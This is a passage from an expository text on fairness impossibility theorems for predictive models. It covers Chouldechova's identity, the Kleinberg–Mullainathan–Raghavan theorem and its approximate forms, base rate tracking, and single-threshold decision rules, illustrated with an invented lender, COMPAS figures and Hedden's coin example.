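The lender would refuse 20% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, but only 5% of those in group B. It could instead try to match a different pair of rates. The next table keeps group A's rates fixed (PPV 80%, TPR 80%, FPR 20%) and shows the results for group B.

| Rates that B shares with A | Remaining rate in B | Counts in B |
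|---|---|---|
| PPV and TPR | FPR of 5% | 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, among 800 repayers |
| TPR and FPR | PPV of 50% | 160 correct flags and 160 wrong ones |
| PPV and FPR | none possible | 160 wrong flags would need 640 correct ones, but only 200 people default |

An imperfect model can have all three rates equal across groups only if it makes no false positives. If the lender flagged half the defaulters in each group and no repayers, the TPR would be 50%, the FPR zero and the PPV 100% in both groups. However, the default rate among unflagged applicants would be 33% in group A and 11% in group B, so approved applicants would still carry a different risk of default in each group.

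In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. If COMPAS had had equal PPVs and equal TPRs, the identity implies that its false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, compared with 52% of white reoffenders). The identity therefore implies that a tool with equal PPVs must have some gap in its error rates when base rates differ, but not that the gap must be as large as the 21 points measured. Some critics of ProPublica preferred a threshold of 7, but Chouldechova found substantial gaps at that threshold too.

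Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, warned against using results like this one to excuse obvious injustice. Every imperfect predictor fails some measure when base rates differ, but this doesn't prove that any particular gap is a mathematical artefact. A developer who blames a gap on base rates should be able to show, as above, how much of the gap the difference in base rates accounts for.

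*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, a calibrated score had nearly equal PPVs in the two groups. Giving each group its own threshold equalised the error rates but lowered the PPV in the group with the lower base rate from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

The identity also provides a quick check on a published audit, since any three of the four quantities determine the fourth. If a vendor reports base rates of 50% and 20% for two groups, but the same PPV, TPR and nonzero false positive rate for both, then at least one figure is wrong or comes from a different set of people.

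### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags, but many tools give the decision-maker a score. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without using a threshold. They asked when a score can be calibrated within groups and also meet both balance conditions, which require that defaulters have the same average score in both groups and that repayers do too. The proof takes four steps.

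1. Calibration fixes each group's average score. Among people with a score of 0.40, 40% have the outcome, so the sum of their scores equals the number of them who have it. Adding up all the score levels, the group's total score equals its number of positives, and its average score equals its base rate. The lender's calibrated scores add up to 500 in group A and 200 in group B, which are the numbers of defaulters.

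2. Let x be the average score of the people in a group for whom the outcome does not occur, and y the average score of those for whom it does. The group's overall average is a weighted average of the two, so

   p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

For a given base rate, the pairs (x, y) that satisfy this equation form a straight line. The line is y = 1 − x for group A and y = 1 − 4x for group B.

3. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the pair must lie on both lines. Setting 1 − x equal to 1 − 4x gives x = 0, and therefore y = 1. The same happens with any two different base rates, because every such line passes through the point (0, 1) and its slope depends on the base rate.

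4. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1. If repayers have an average score of 0, every repayer has a score of 0, and if defaulters have an average of 1, every defaulter has a score of 1. The score therefore predicts perfectly.

The lender's calibrated scores are far from that point. Repayers average 0.32 and defaulters 0.68 in group A, while repayers average 0.134 and defaulters 0.464 in group B. Each pair lies on its group's line. When a model has little information about an applicant, a calibrated score has to stay near the base rate of similar people, which tends to pull repayers' scores towards 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

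The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Perfect prediction depends on the data as well as the model, because everyone with the same recorded characteristics must have the same outcome. If two applicants have identical records and only one defaults, no algorithm can predict perfectly.

When the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and a score can satisfy all three conditions without being perfect, but it may not. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people default in each of two groups. A model gives half of the first group a score of 0.80 and the rest 0.20, and gives everyone in the second group 0.50. Both sets of scores can be calibrated, but the average score among defaulters is then 0.68 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. Giving everyone a score of 0.50 would satisfy all three conditions but would be useless for choosing between applicants.

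Whether base rates are equal can depend on the outcome label. In the earlier policing example, both groups reoffended at the same rate, and the tool met every criterion for decisions when judged by true reoffending. It failed predictive parity and equalized odds when judged by arrest records, which gave base rates of 30% and 10%. The policing caused this conflict, but a tester who saw only the arrests might conclude that the groups' base rates made it unavoidable.

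The theorem also concerns a single score and does not prevent a calibrated score from leading to decisions with equal error rates, as the lender's scores do at a threshold of 0.30. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied the general case, in which a developer supplies a calibrated score to a rational decision-maker. They found that some calibrated scores lead the decision-maker to equal error rates, and they gave an algorithm for producing such scores. Equal error rates will usually still require giving up some accuracy, and the flags can still have different PPVs, as the lender's do.

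### Any two of the three families conflict

A popular summary of these results, as in the title of mathbabe's blog post *two out of three fairness criteria can be satisfied* (2017), is that a developer can have two fairness criteria out of three. This is true for some sets of three. For example, the lender could have equal PPVs and equal TPRs if it accepted unequal false positive rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that calibrated scores can satisfy one error-rate condition, such as equal false negative rates, but not two. Even then, any method that achieves this does no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

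The mistake is to apply the summary to independence, separation and sufficiency. Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates both belong to separation, so a theorem about those two conditions and calibration involves only two families. Smola and Smola brought the conflicts between all three families together in one theorem. When base rates differ, this is what each pair leaves:

| Pair | Scores that satisfy both |
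|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | only perfect scores |
| Independence and separation | only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | none |

**Separation and sufficiency.** Kleinberg and colleagues assumed calibration, which is stricter than sufficiency, but Smola and Smola's proof extends the result to sufficiency. If people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, a tester can replace each score with that rate. A COMPAS score of 7, for instance, would become the reoffending rate of defendants who scored 7. The new score is calibrated within groups. It also satisfies separation if the old one did, because the tester has only relabelled the values. The four-step proof then applies, so the new score must predict perfectly.

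**Independence and separation.** The flag rate in any group combines the flags on people who have the outcome with the flags on people who do not:

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If the groups share the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in flag rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

For the lender, this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the 18-point gap in its flag rates. Equal flag rates would require the TPR to equal the FPR. The lender would then refuse defaulters and repayers equally often, which is no better than choosing at random.

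*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of a model that satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. A bank uses the model to select mortgage applicants who are likely to repay. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom will repay, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom will. In each group, the model selects 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who won't. A third of the experienced workers it selects will therefore repay, and a tenth of the young ones, just as if the bank had selected at random.

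Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because a tester can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on it. But a tester who doesn't know the outcomes can't calculate base rates, so this advice is hard to follow in the cases where demographic parity is most convenient.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, used the same equation to show that under equalized odds, the gap in flag rates is smaller than the gap in base rates but never zero. This holds for an imperfect model with some predictive power, because its TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1. The lender's flag-rate gap is 60% of the 30-point gap in base rates. A more accurate model that kept equalized odds would bring the flag-rate gap closer to 30 points,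 moving the lender further from demographic parity.

This conflict depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose that 30% of borrowers in one group default, 40% pay late and 30% pay on time, while the proportions in the other group are 20%, 60% and 20%. A model that flags 90% of defaulters, 50% of late payers and 10% of punctual payers in each group flags 50% of borrowers in both. It satisfies demographic parity and has the same error rates in both groups for every outcome, yet its flags are still informative about whether borrowers will repay on time.

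**Independence and sufficiency.** The first step of the four-step proof shows that a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. Independence requires the same average in both groups, so a calibrated score violates it when the base rates differ. The relabelling described above extends this argument from calibration to sufficiency. Even a perfect score fails independence in this case, because its average in each group is also the base rate.

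For decisions, the base rate is again a weighted average:

p = flag rate × PPV + (1 − flag rate) × outcome rate among unflagged people

If every rate on the right-hand side were the same in both groups, the base rates would be the same too. Suppose the lender keeps flagging 500 applicants in group A and starts flagging 500 in group B. Even if those 500 include all 200 applicants in B who will default, the PPV in B is only 40%, compared with 80% in A.

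Demographic parity is compatible with predictive parity by itself, because predictive parity ignores the people the model does not flag. The lender could flag 80 applicants in each group, all with a calibrated score of 0.80. Both groups would then have a flag rate of 8% and a PPV of 80%. A tester who saw only these matching rates would miss that 47% of the unflagged applicants in group A would default, compared with 15% in group B, and that the lender would catch 13% of defaulters in A and 32% in B.

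Miconi suggested assessing a proposed fairness measure by asking whether a perfect predictor would satisfy it. Demographic parity fails this test when base rates differ, since a perfect predictor would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Whether this counts against demographic parity is a moral question that depends on the purpose of the decision.

Miconi replaced demographic parity with the ratio of people flagged to people who actually have the outcome, which a perfect predictor equalises. COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants by this measure, because it flagged 59% of them and 51% reoffended, while it flagged 35% of white defendants and 39% reoffended. Miconi proved that, for a predictor that makes both kinds of error, equalising this ratio also conflicts with equalized odds and with full sufficiency for flags. A developer can still equalise one rate from each of those two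 criteria. If the lender had a PPV and TPR of 80% in both groups, it would flag as many people as default, 500 in A and 200 in B, but the false positive rates would differ.

### Whether a weaker condition than calibration avoids the conflict

Calibration requires scores to be accurate and to mean the same thing in both groups. If the accuracy requirement causes the conflict, a condition that only compares groups might be compatible with equal error rates.

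The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed such a condition in 2022, called base rate tracking. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argued that a weak form of calibration is not enough to make an algorithm fair and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. It requires that

average score in A − base rate in A = average score in B − base rate in B

One criterion requires that two groups' average scores differ only as much as their base rates do. The averages may be too high or too low, as long as they are off by the same amount in the same direction for both groups.

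Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, showed that calibration implies base rate tracking but not the reverse. In their example, two of the three people in the first group and one of the three in the second have the predicted property, so the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. An algorithm gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2. Each group's average score exceeds its base rate by 1/6, which satisfies base rate tracking, but neither score is calibrated.

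The weaker condition still conflicts with equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues used "equalised odds" for the two balance conditions on average scores. With x and y as before, a group's average score minus its base rate is

x − p × (1 + x − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, this is possible only when 1 + x − y = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must again be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

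Eva suggested comparing groups by the ratio of average score to base rate instead of the difference between them. In the six-person example, the ratios are 1.25 and 1.5, so an algorithm can pass the difference version and fail the ratio version. Stewart and colleagues proved that the ratio version also conflicts with the balance conditions. They suggest that their theorem may bear more directly on fairness than the original one, because base rate tracking still compares groups but, unlike calibration, does not require accuracy.

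Some conditions weaker than calibration avoid the conflict with equalized odds. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduced one called Spanning, which calibration implies and which is consistent with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. The theorems therefore don't rule out every compromise between calibration and equalized odds, but anyone who adopts a weaker condition has to explain why it still captures what made calibration desirable.

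### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

All of these results concern criteria that cannot hold together, and they apply only when base rates differ. Smola and Smola also proved that a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate a criterion that is not on it, even when base rates are equal and the listed criteria do not conflict.

The proof treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of averages. Demographic parity, for example, assigns each person a 1 if the model flags them and a 0 if it does not, then compares the groups' averages. Other criteria average a different quantity, or average only among people with the same outcome. If the groups' data differ in any way, some quantity has a different average in each group. A checklist of criteria requires only the averages it lists to be equal, so the groups can still differ on others.

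Suppose the checklist contains one item, equal average scores, and that two groups of 1,000 people have these calibrated scores.

| Score | People in the first group | People in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 400 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.50 and a base rate of 50%, so the model passes a test that compares average scores with base rates. But at a threshold of 0.60, it flags 30% of the first group and 40% of the second, and it catches 48% of the positives in the first and 64% in the second.

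The tester could tell these two groups apart by adding the flag rate at 0.60 to the checklist. But if the score had a fourth possible value, another pair of groups could pass both tests and still differ. In general, a checklist of m criteria imposes m + 1 conditions on the second group, one for each criterion and one because the group's shares must add up to 100%. If people fall into at least m + 2 types, there are more shares to adjust than conditions to meet, so the mix of types can always change without affecting any item on the checklist.

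Calibration sets a condition for every value of the score, which can mean infinitely many conditions, but they all depend only on scores and outcomes. Smola and Smola showed that two groups can match in base rate, in how their scores are distributed and in error rates wherever the threshold is set, while the people in them differ in ways that the score does not capture.

The theorem sets an extreme standard, under which any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion, even if one group of loan applicants is just two years older on average. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. A finite checklist can still succeed at a narrower task. If the data can take only a limited number of values, enough well-chosen criteria will establish that the groups are identical. If a tester cares only about the averages of ten features and weighted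 sums of them, ten tests are enough.

Smola and Smola used three datasets to measure how much a checklist misses: a standard income dataset, Californian census data, and COMPAS. They first adjusted the groups so that the average of every feature matched exactly. A statistical test that compared more than averages still detected differences between the groups in all three datasets.

Criteria can also be based on the patterns that account for most of the variation between people. It took 2 such criteria on COMPAS, 12 on the income data and 30 on the census data to reduce the difference between the groups, measured as a squared distance, to 10% of its original size. A short, well-chosen list can therefore cover most of the difference, but these criteria were mathematical combinations of features that no regulator would think to write down. A single criterion built from the observed difference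 between the groups, however, captured nearly all of it. A tester can therefore learn more by finding where the groups differ, and then asking which of those differences matter for the decision, than by adding more standard criteria.

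## How much conflict remains when criteria need only hold approximately

The theorems in the previous section rule out exact equality, but few testers require it. A regulator might accept a five-point difference in false positive rates, and many samples don't have enough data to detect a smaller one. When every criterion allows some deviation, the remaining conflict depends on how large a gap the base rates force on a model of a given accuracy.

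### Approximate versions of the theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose a score meets calibration and both balance conditions to within a relative error of ε, so that repayers' average score in one group, for example, is at most 1 + ε times the average in the other. Then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the people for whom the outcome occurs have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The function f shrinks to zero as ε does. The theorem does not specify f, but the proof ends with one that works:

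f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, which is more than the 0.30 difference between the lender's base rates, so the theorem places no limit on the lender's scores. With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, and defaulters would need an average score of nearly 0.9. Group B's repayers have an average score of 0.134, and 1% of that is about a tenth of a percentage point, a far stricter tolerance than any realistic policy would set.

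Pleiss and colleagues gave a bound with an explicit constant but warned that they did not intend it to be tight. For the lender's base rates, the constant is 4,096. If a calibrated score had balance gaps of five percentage points, the bound would limit repayers' average score to 205, which is no restriction because scores cannot exceed 1.

Smola and Smola derived an equation that a practitioner can use directly. Let x again be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters. For a calibrated score,

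(pA − pB) × (xA + 1 − yA) = pB × (yA − yB) + (1 − pB) × (xA − xB)

The second bracket on the left adds up the score's errors in group A, since a perfect score has x = 0 and y = 1. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. For the lender's calibrated scores, the base rates differ by 0.30 and the errors in group A add up to 0.64, so the weighted average of the gaps must be 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192, or about 19 points. To bring both gaps within five points and stay calibrated, the lender would have to cut the errors in group A from 0.64 to at most 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The errors of a calibrated score never add up to more than 1, so the average gap that calibration requires is never larger than the difference in base rates.

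### Small tolerances and large differences in base rates

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argued that small tolerances allow a large set of workable models. They let two groups differ slightly in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, and counted the combinations of rates, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfied Chouldechova's identity in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a five-point tolerance, they found workable models for base-rate differences of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20.

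The counts include every arithmetically possible combination of rates, even if no one has good enough data to build such a model. The identity also shows how accurate the model would have to be. For a model that correctly identifies 80% of positives in the group with the higher base rate, the last column shows the highest false positive rate in that group at which all three gaps between the groups can stay within five points.

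| Base rates | Difference | Highest workable FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | about 41% |
| 50% and 30% | 20 points | about 14% |
| 50% and 20% | 30 points | about 9% |
| 20% and 10% | 10 points | about 12% |

The lender's model has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% in both groups, but its positive predictive value (PPV) is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. If B's base rate were 40%, the lender could meet the tolerance by lowering the FPR in B to 17%, which would give a PPV of 76%. At B's actual base rate of 20%, even a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% would raise the PPV only to 59%, still 21 points below A's.

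The last row of the table agrees with another finding by Bell and colleagues, that the criteria are easier to satisfy approximately when base rates are near 50%. The identity depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, which is 1.5 for base rates of 50% and 40% but 2.25 for 20% and 10%. A 20-point difference in base rates already makes the criteria hard to satisfy together. The simulated score in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, with base rates of 50% and 30%, had false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3% at a common threshold, well outside the limit.

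Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected attribute. For each combination, they used a solver to search for a list of people that met the tolerances even though 30% of those listed were false positives. The solver found such a list, for at least one list length, in 29 of the 32 combinations. One failure was a Ukrainian school test in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. In a task about travel time, the base rates of racial groups differed more, by 21 points, but were closer to 50%, and lists containing anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people met the tolerances.

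This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the solver was given everyone's outcome. A model that has only people's records might not find a suitable list, and Bell and colleagues left open how to find a model that could.

Approximate criteria are also easier to meet when few people are flagged. If the lender flagged only 20 people in each group, all with a calibrated score of 0.80, the PPV would be 80% in both. The TPRs would be 3% and 8%, and both FPRs would be below 1%. Every gap would be within five points despite the 30-point difference in base rates, but the lender would miss more than 90% of defaulters in each group. Such a short list may be acceptable for a school with tutors for 5% of its pupils, but it would be useless to a lender trying to avoid losses.

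Researchers have since had some success finding such models. The method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) kept the gaps between groups in PPV, TPR and the outcome rate among unflagged people within set tolerances, with accuracy close to that of an ideal benchmark. Meeting several such conditions was harder with more than one protected attribute. One likely reason is that splitting groups further never reduces the largest difference in base rates, as Bell and colleagues showed.

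### How much signal a given amount of unfairness allows

Smola and Smola also proved a bound for criteria that compare flag rates and error rates. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure predictive signal as TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in flag rates + larger error-rate gap) / difference in base rates

The bound extends the earlier equation for equalized odds to groups whose error rates differ. The gap in flag rates then equals one group's TPR − FPR times the difference in base rates, plus a weighted average of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Unequal error rates can offset some of the effect of the base rates, but by no more than the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

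The lender's model has an 18-point gap in flag rates and no gap in error rates, so the bound is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60, which equals the model's signal of 0.80 − 0.20. No model with this much signal in either group could have a smaller sum of the two gaps. A policy that allowed only five points for each gap would limit the signal to 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. If the base rates were 10 points apart, the same policy would impose no limit.

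The bound can also reveal gaps that base rates do not explain. COMPAS had a signal of 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, and the base rates were 12 points apart, so the gaps in flag rates and false positive rates needed to total only about 3.5 points. They totalled 45, with 24 points in flag rates and 21 in false positive rates. A rule with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 31% in both groups would have about the same signal and a flag-rate gap of 3.5 points. But its PPVs would be 67% and 56%, further apart than COMPAS's 63% and 59%. The bound does not cover PPV, so testing for predictive parity also requires Chouldechova's identity.

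A developer can reduce the flag-rate gap and stay on the bound by giving up signal. If the lender approved a random half of applicants without consulting the model, the TPR would fall to 40% and the FPR to 10%. The flag-rate gap would halve to 9 points, and so would the signal, to 0.30. This works up to the most informative rule that satisfies equalized odds. Beyond that point, the best possible trade-off depends on the data, and Smola and Smola calculate it with a linear program:

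1. Train a model to estimate each person's probability of the outcome, and use it to score people whose records it did not learn from.
2. In each group, choose the threshold at random from the scores that occur there. If the lender used 0.30 for half of group B and 0.50 for the rest, for example, the TPR would be 56%, halfway between 80% and 32%. Every rate is an average of this kind, which makes the problem linear in the probabilities of the thresholds.
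3. For each permitted total of the two gaps, find the probabilities that give the highest TPR − FPR.

They ran this program on the three datasets from their checklist experiments. The groups are men and women in the Adult dataset, and white and non-white people in the Californian data. The outcome in both is income.

| | Adult | COMPAS | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in base rates | 20 points | 13 points | 9 points |
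| Best signal in each group | 0.63 and 0.73 | 0.37 and 0.31 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Best signal under equalized odds | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Flag-rate gap this requires | 13 points | 4 points | 5 points |

The last row is the signal multiplied by the difference in base rates. In all 30 runs (ten random splits of each dataset), equalized odds preserved all the signal that thresholds could extract in the harder-to-predict group. The only loss was in the other group, whose predictions had to become less informative.

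Measuring how close a fitted rule stays to the bound on new people is a more useful test than checking whether any rule breaks it, since none can. For the most informative equalized-odds rule, the total gap on new data exceeded the minimum for its signal by 0.5% in California, 9% on Adult and 87% on COMPAS. The COMPAS sample was too small to tell whether the rule was really off the bound. Smola and Smola disclose that they chose this way of averaging the runs after seeing the figures. The alternative gives excesses of 10%, 17% and 160%.

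### Features that hide the group

Some developers try to avoid the conflict by changing the data. Fair representation learning converts people's records into features that hide their group, in the hope that any model trained on those features will be fair. Smola and Smola showed that, when base rates differ, features that completely hide the group carry no information about the outcome.

Suppose a lender replaces each applicant's record with a single mark, "high" or "low". If the mark carries no information about the applicant's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, it satisfies both demographic parity (independence) and equalized odds (separation). Because these criteria conflict, such a mark cannot help predict default.

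The result requires that the label not reveal a person's group, either overall or once it is known whether they repaid. If the lender marked the riskier half of each group as "high", the label would not reveal the group overall and would still help to predict default. But with the lender's calibrated scores, about 41% of repayers in B would be marked "high", compared with 20% in A.

Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair-feature model on the same datasets, varying the weight placed on fairness relative to accuracy. Most results fell well below the bound, so the models had larger gaps than their signal required.

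### Calibration with one equal error rate

A developer who insists on calibration can still try to equalise one error rate. Pleiss and colleagues define the false positive rate for scores as the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative rate as one minus the average score of people with it. Their method takes the group with the lower error rate and gives a random share of its members the group's base rate instead of their own scores. The scores remain calibrated because the people chosen have the outcome at the base rate. The group's error rate rises in proportion to the share chosen.

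The lender cannot use this method yet. Repayers have an average score of 0.32 in A and 0.134 in B. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.20 would raise the average for repayers there to only 0.20, and no calibrated score can raise it further. The lender cannot equalise the false negative rate either, because it is 0.54 in B and cannot exceed 0.50 in A.

If a better model reduced repayers' average score in A to 0.167, the lender could match that average in B by giving half of B's applicants a score of 0.20 regardless of their records. The change in B would help nobody in A, and it would widen the gap in average score between the two groups' defaulters from 37 to 50 points. Pleiss and colleagues raised a similar objection to their own method, which makes predictions worse for one group and chooses the people affected at random. But no calibrated alternative does better with the same models.

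The method was tested on three datasets. On income data, equalising the false negative rate between men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart disease data, equalising a combined error measure that weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm required little change. On COMPAS, equalising the false positive rate was impossible for the same reason as at the lender. The only remedy would be better predictions for Black defendants, through more data or more informative features.

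### What to compute before calling two criteria incompatible

A tester needs a tolerance for each criterion and the difference in base rates, with its margin of error. For the lender, that difference is 30 points, plus or minus 4. The criteria being tested determine which formula to use. Chouldechova's identity gives the smallest PPV gap possible at the permitted error rates. The signal bound applies to flag rates and error rates, and the equation for calibrated scores applies to the balance conditions.

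Passing these checks doesn't prove that a suitable model exists. The tester also has to either try different thresholds in each group on real scores or run the linear program, then confirm the result on new data.

Base rates can also change once people respond to the model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes classifiers that achieve equal error rates and equal PPVs across groups when people adjust their behaviour to the rule. By Chouldechova's identity, a classifier with some true positives and some false positives can do this only if the new behaviour makes the groups' base rates equal. A tester should therefore recalculate base rates after deployment.

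A tester should state the conditions under which a conclusion holds. The lender's tester could report that, at current base rates, a model that catches 80% of group A's defaulters and wrongly flags more than about 9% of group A's repayers cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity within a five-point tolerance.

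## Choosing which criterion should take priority

When no model can meet two criteria within acceptable tolerances, someone has to decide which criterion to give up. The theorems can't settle this choice, because it depends on what harm unequal rates between groups cause and to whom, and on whether the inequality is wrong in itself or only a side effect of judging everyone by the same rule.

### What each criterion guards against

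Demographic parity guards against excluding a group from a benefit or placing a disproportionate burden on it, whatever the reason for the disparity. It matters most when people distrust the recorded outcomes or when a diverse intake is itself a goal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) mention education, where a diverse student body may benefit every student. The strongest objection is that even a perfectly accurate predictor would fail the criterion whenever base rates differed between groups.

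Equalized odds guards against treating people differently when they behave the same way. Stewart and colleagues describe its version for scores as a ban on making more favourable mistakes for one group than for another. It matters most when an error seriously harms someone who did nothing to deserve it, and when the record of who did what is reliable. Its weakness is that each group's error rates depend on its members, so the rates can differ even when the model applies one rule to everyone. Equal opportunity has the same weakness, and it places no limit on wrongful flags, but it suits flags that bring help to people who need it.

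Predictive parity guards against flagging one group on weaker evidence. If police searches of one group turn up drugs less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker evidence. Predictive parity matters most when a decision-maker sees only the flag and has to know how far to trust it. But *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) points out that these success rates can differ without any discrimination if the groups have different distributions of risk. It found that comparing them gave misleading results on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Likewise, the invented lender's positive predictive values of 80% and 50% can come from a single threshold on calibrated scores.

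Calibration within groups helps prevent a score from overstating the risk of one group's members. For example, women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with comparable criminal records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin has adopted gender-specific tools for this reason. Calibration matters most when many people use the same score for different purposes and each chooses a threshold.

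The main objection to prioritising calibration is that a bank can discriminate with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans based on neighbourhood. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to a minority could score people only by where they live and ignore their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank will refuse creditworthy people who live in risky areas.

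Base rate tracking guards against scoring one group much higher on average than the other when the outcome is about equally common in both. Since it compares only averages, it can hold even if the scores are badly wrong about individuals.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel favour a different approach from equalising any of these rates. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if that helps, and then apply the same threshold to everybody. The threshold comes from the costs of the two errors. For an applicant with a risk r of default, refusing is better than lending when

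r × cost of a default > (1 − r) × cost of a wrongful refusal

which is the same as

r > cost of a wrongful refusal / (cost of a wrongful refusal + cost of a default)

If a default costs $7,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $3,000, the threshold for refusing a loan is a 0.30 probability of default. If the two cost the same, it is 0.50. Two applicants with the same risk get the same decision whatever group they belong to, and no other rule based on the same information has a lower expected cost in either group.

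This rule usually produces unequal error rates, even when base rates are equal. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns, Easton and Weston, apply for loans, and the lender knows everyone's true risk and refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.50.

| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and their risk of default | 40 at 60%, 60 at 10% | 50 at 40%, 50 at 20% |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% |
| Applicants refused | 40 | 0 |
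| True positive rate | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| False positive rate | 16 of 70 (23%) | 0 of 70 (0%) |

Easton's repayers face a 23% chance of refusal and Weston's face none, although the lender treats any two people with the same risk identically. The gap arises because Easton has more people at the extremes. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made the same point about pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), using two groups with equal average risk but different tails in their risk distributions. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they are a poor measure of how the lender treats people at the margin. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) still lists it among the known problems with comparing error rates.

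To equalise the false positive rates, the lender could refuse about 27 of the 50 Weston applicants with a 40% risk, chosen at random. Alternatively, it could lend to everyone in Easton, including the 40 people with a 60% risk, of whom 24 would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that corrections like these treat low-risk people as high-risk or high-risk people as low-risk, which can harm members of every group.

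Different decision thresholds for different groups may sometimes be justified. A bank might reasonably vary its lending standards by group to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a university might vary its admissions standards to get a diverse student body. In such cases, the reason for the different standards is the benefit they bring, and equalizing error rates across groups may not produce that benefit.

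### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considered eleven criteria and concluded that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a biased coin labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

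1. A criterion is necessary for fairness only if every fair predictor meets it. One perfectly fair predictor that fails it is enough to refute it.
2. The coin-reading predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact about each person. That fact is not a proxy for the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.
3. With a suitable assignment of coins and rooms, this predictor fails all ten of the other criteria at once, even when the base rates are equal.

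So none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Hedden supports the third premise with an example of two rooms of 20 people, each with a coin. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, each room has 10 people whose coins land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
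| Flag rate (heads predicted) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

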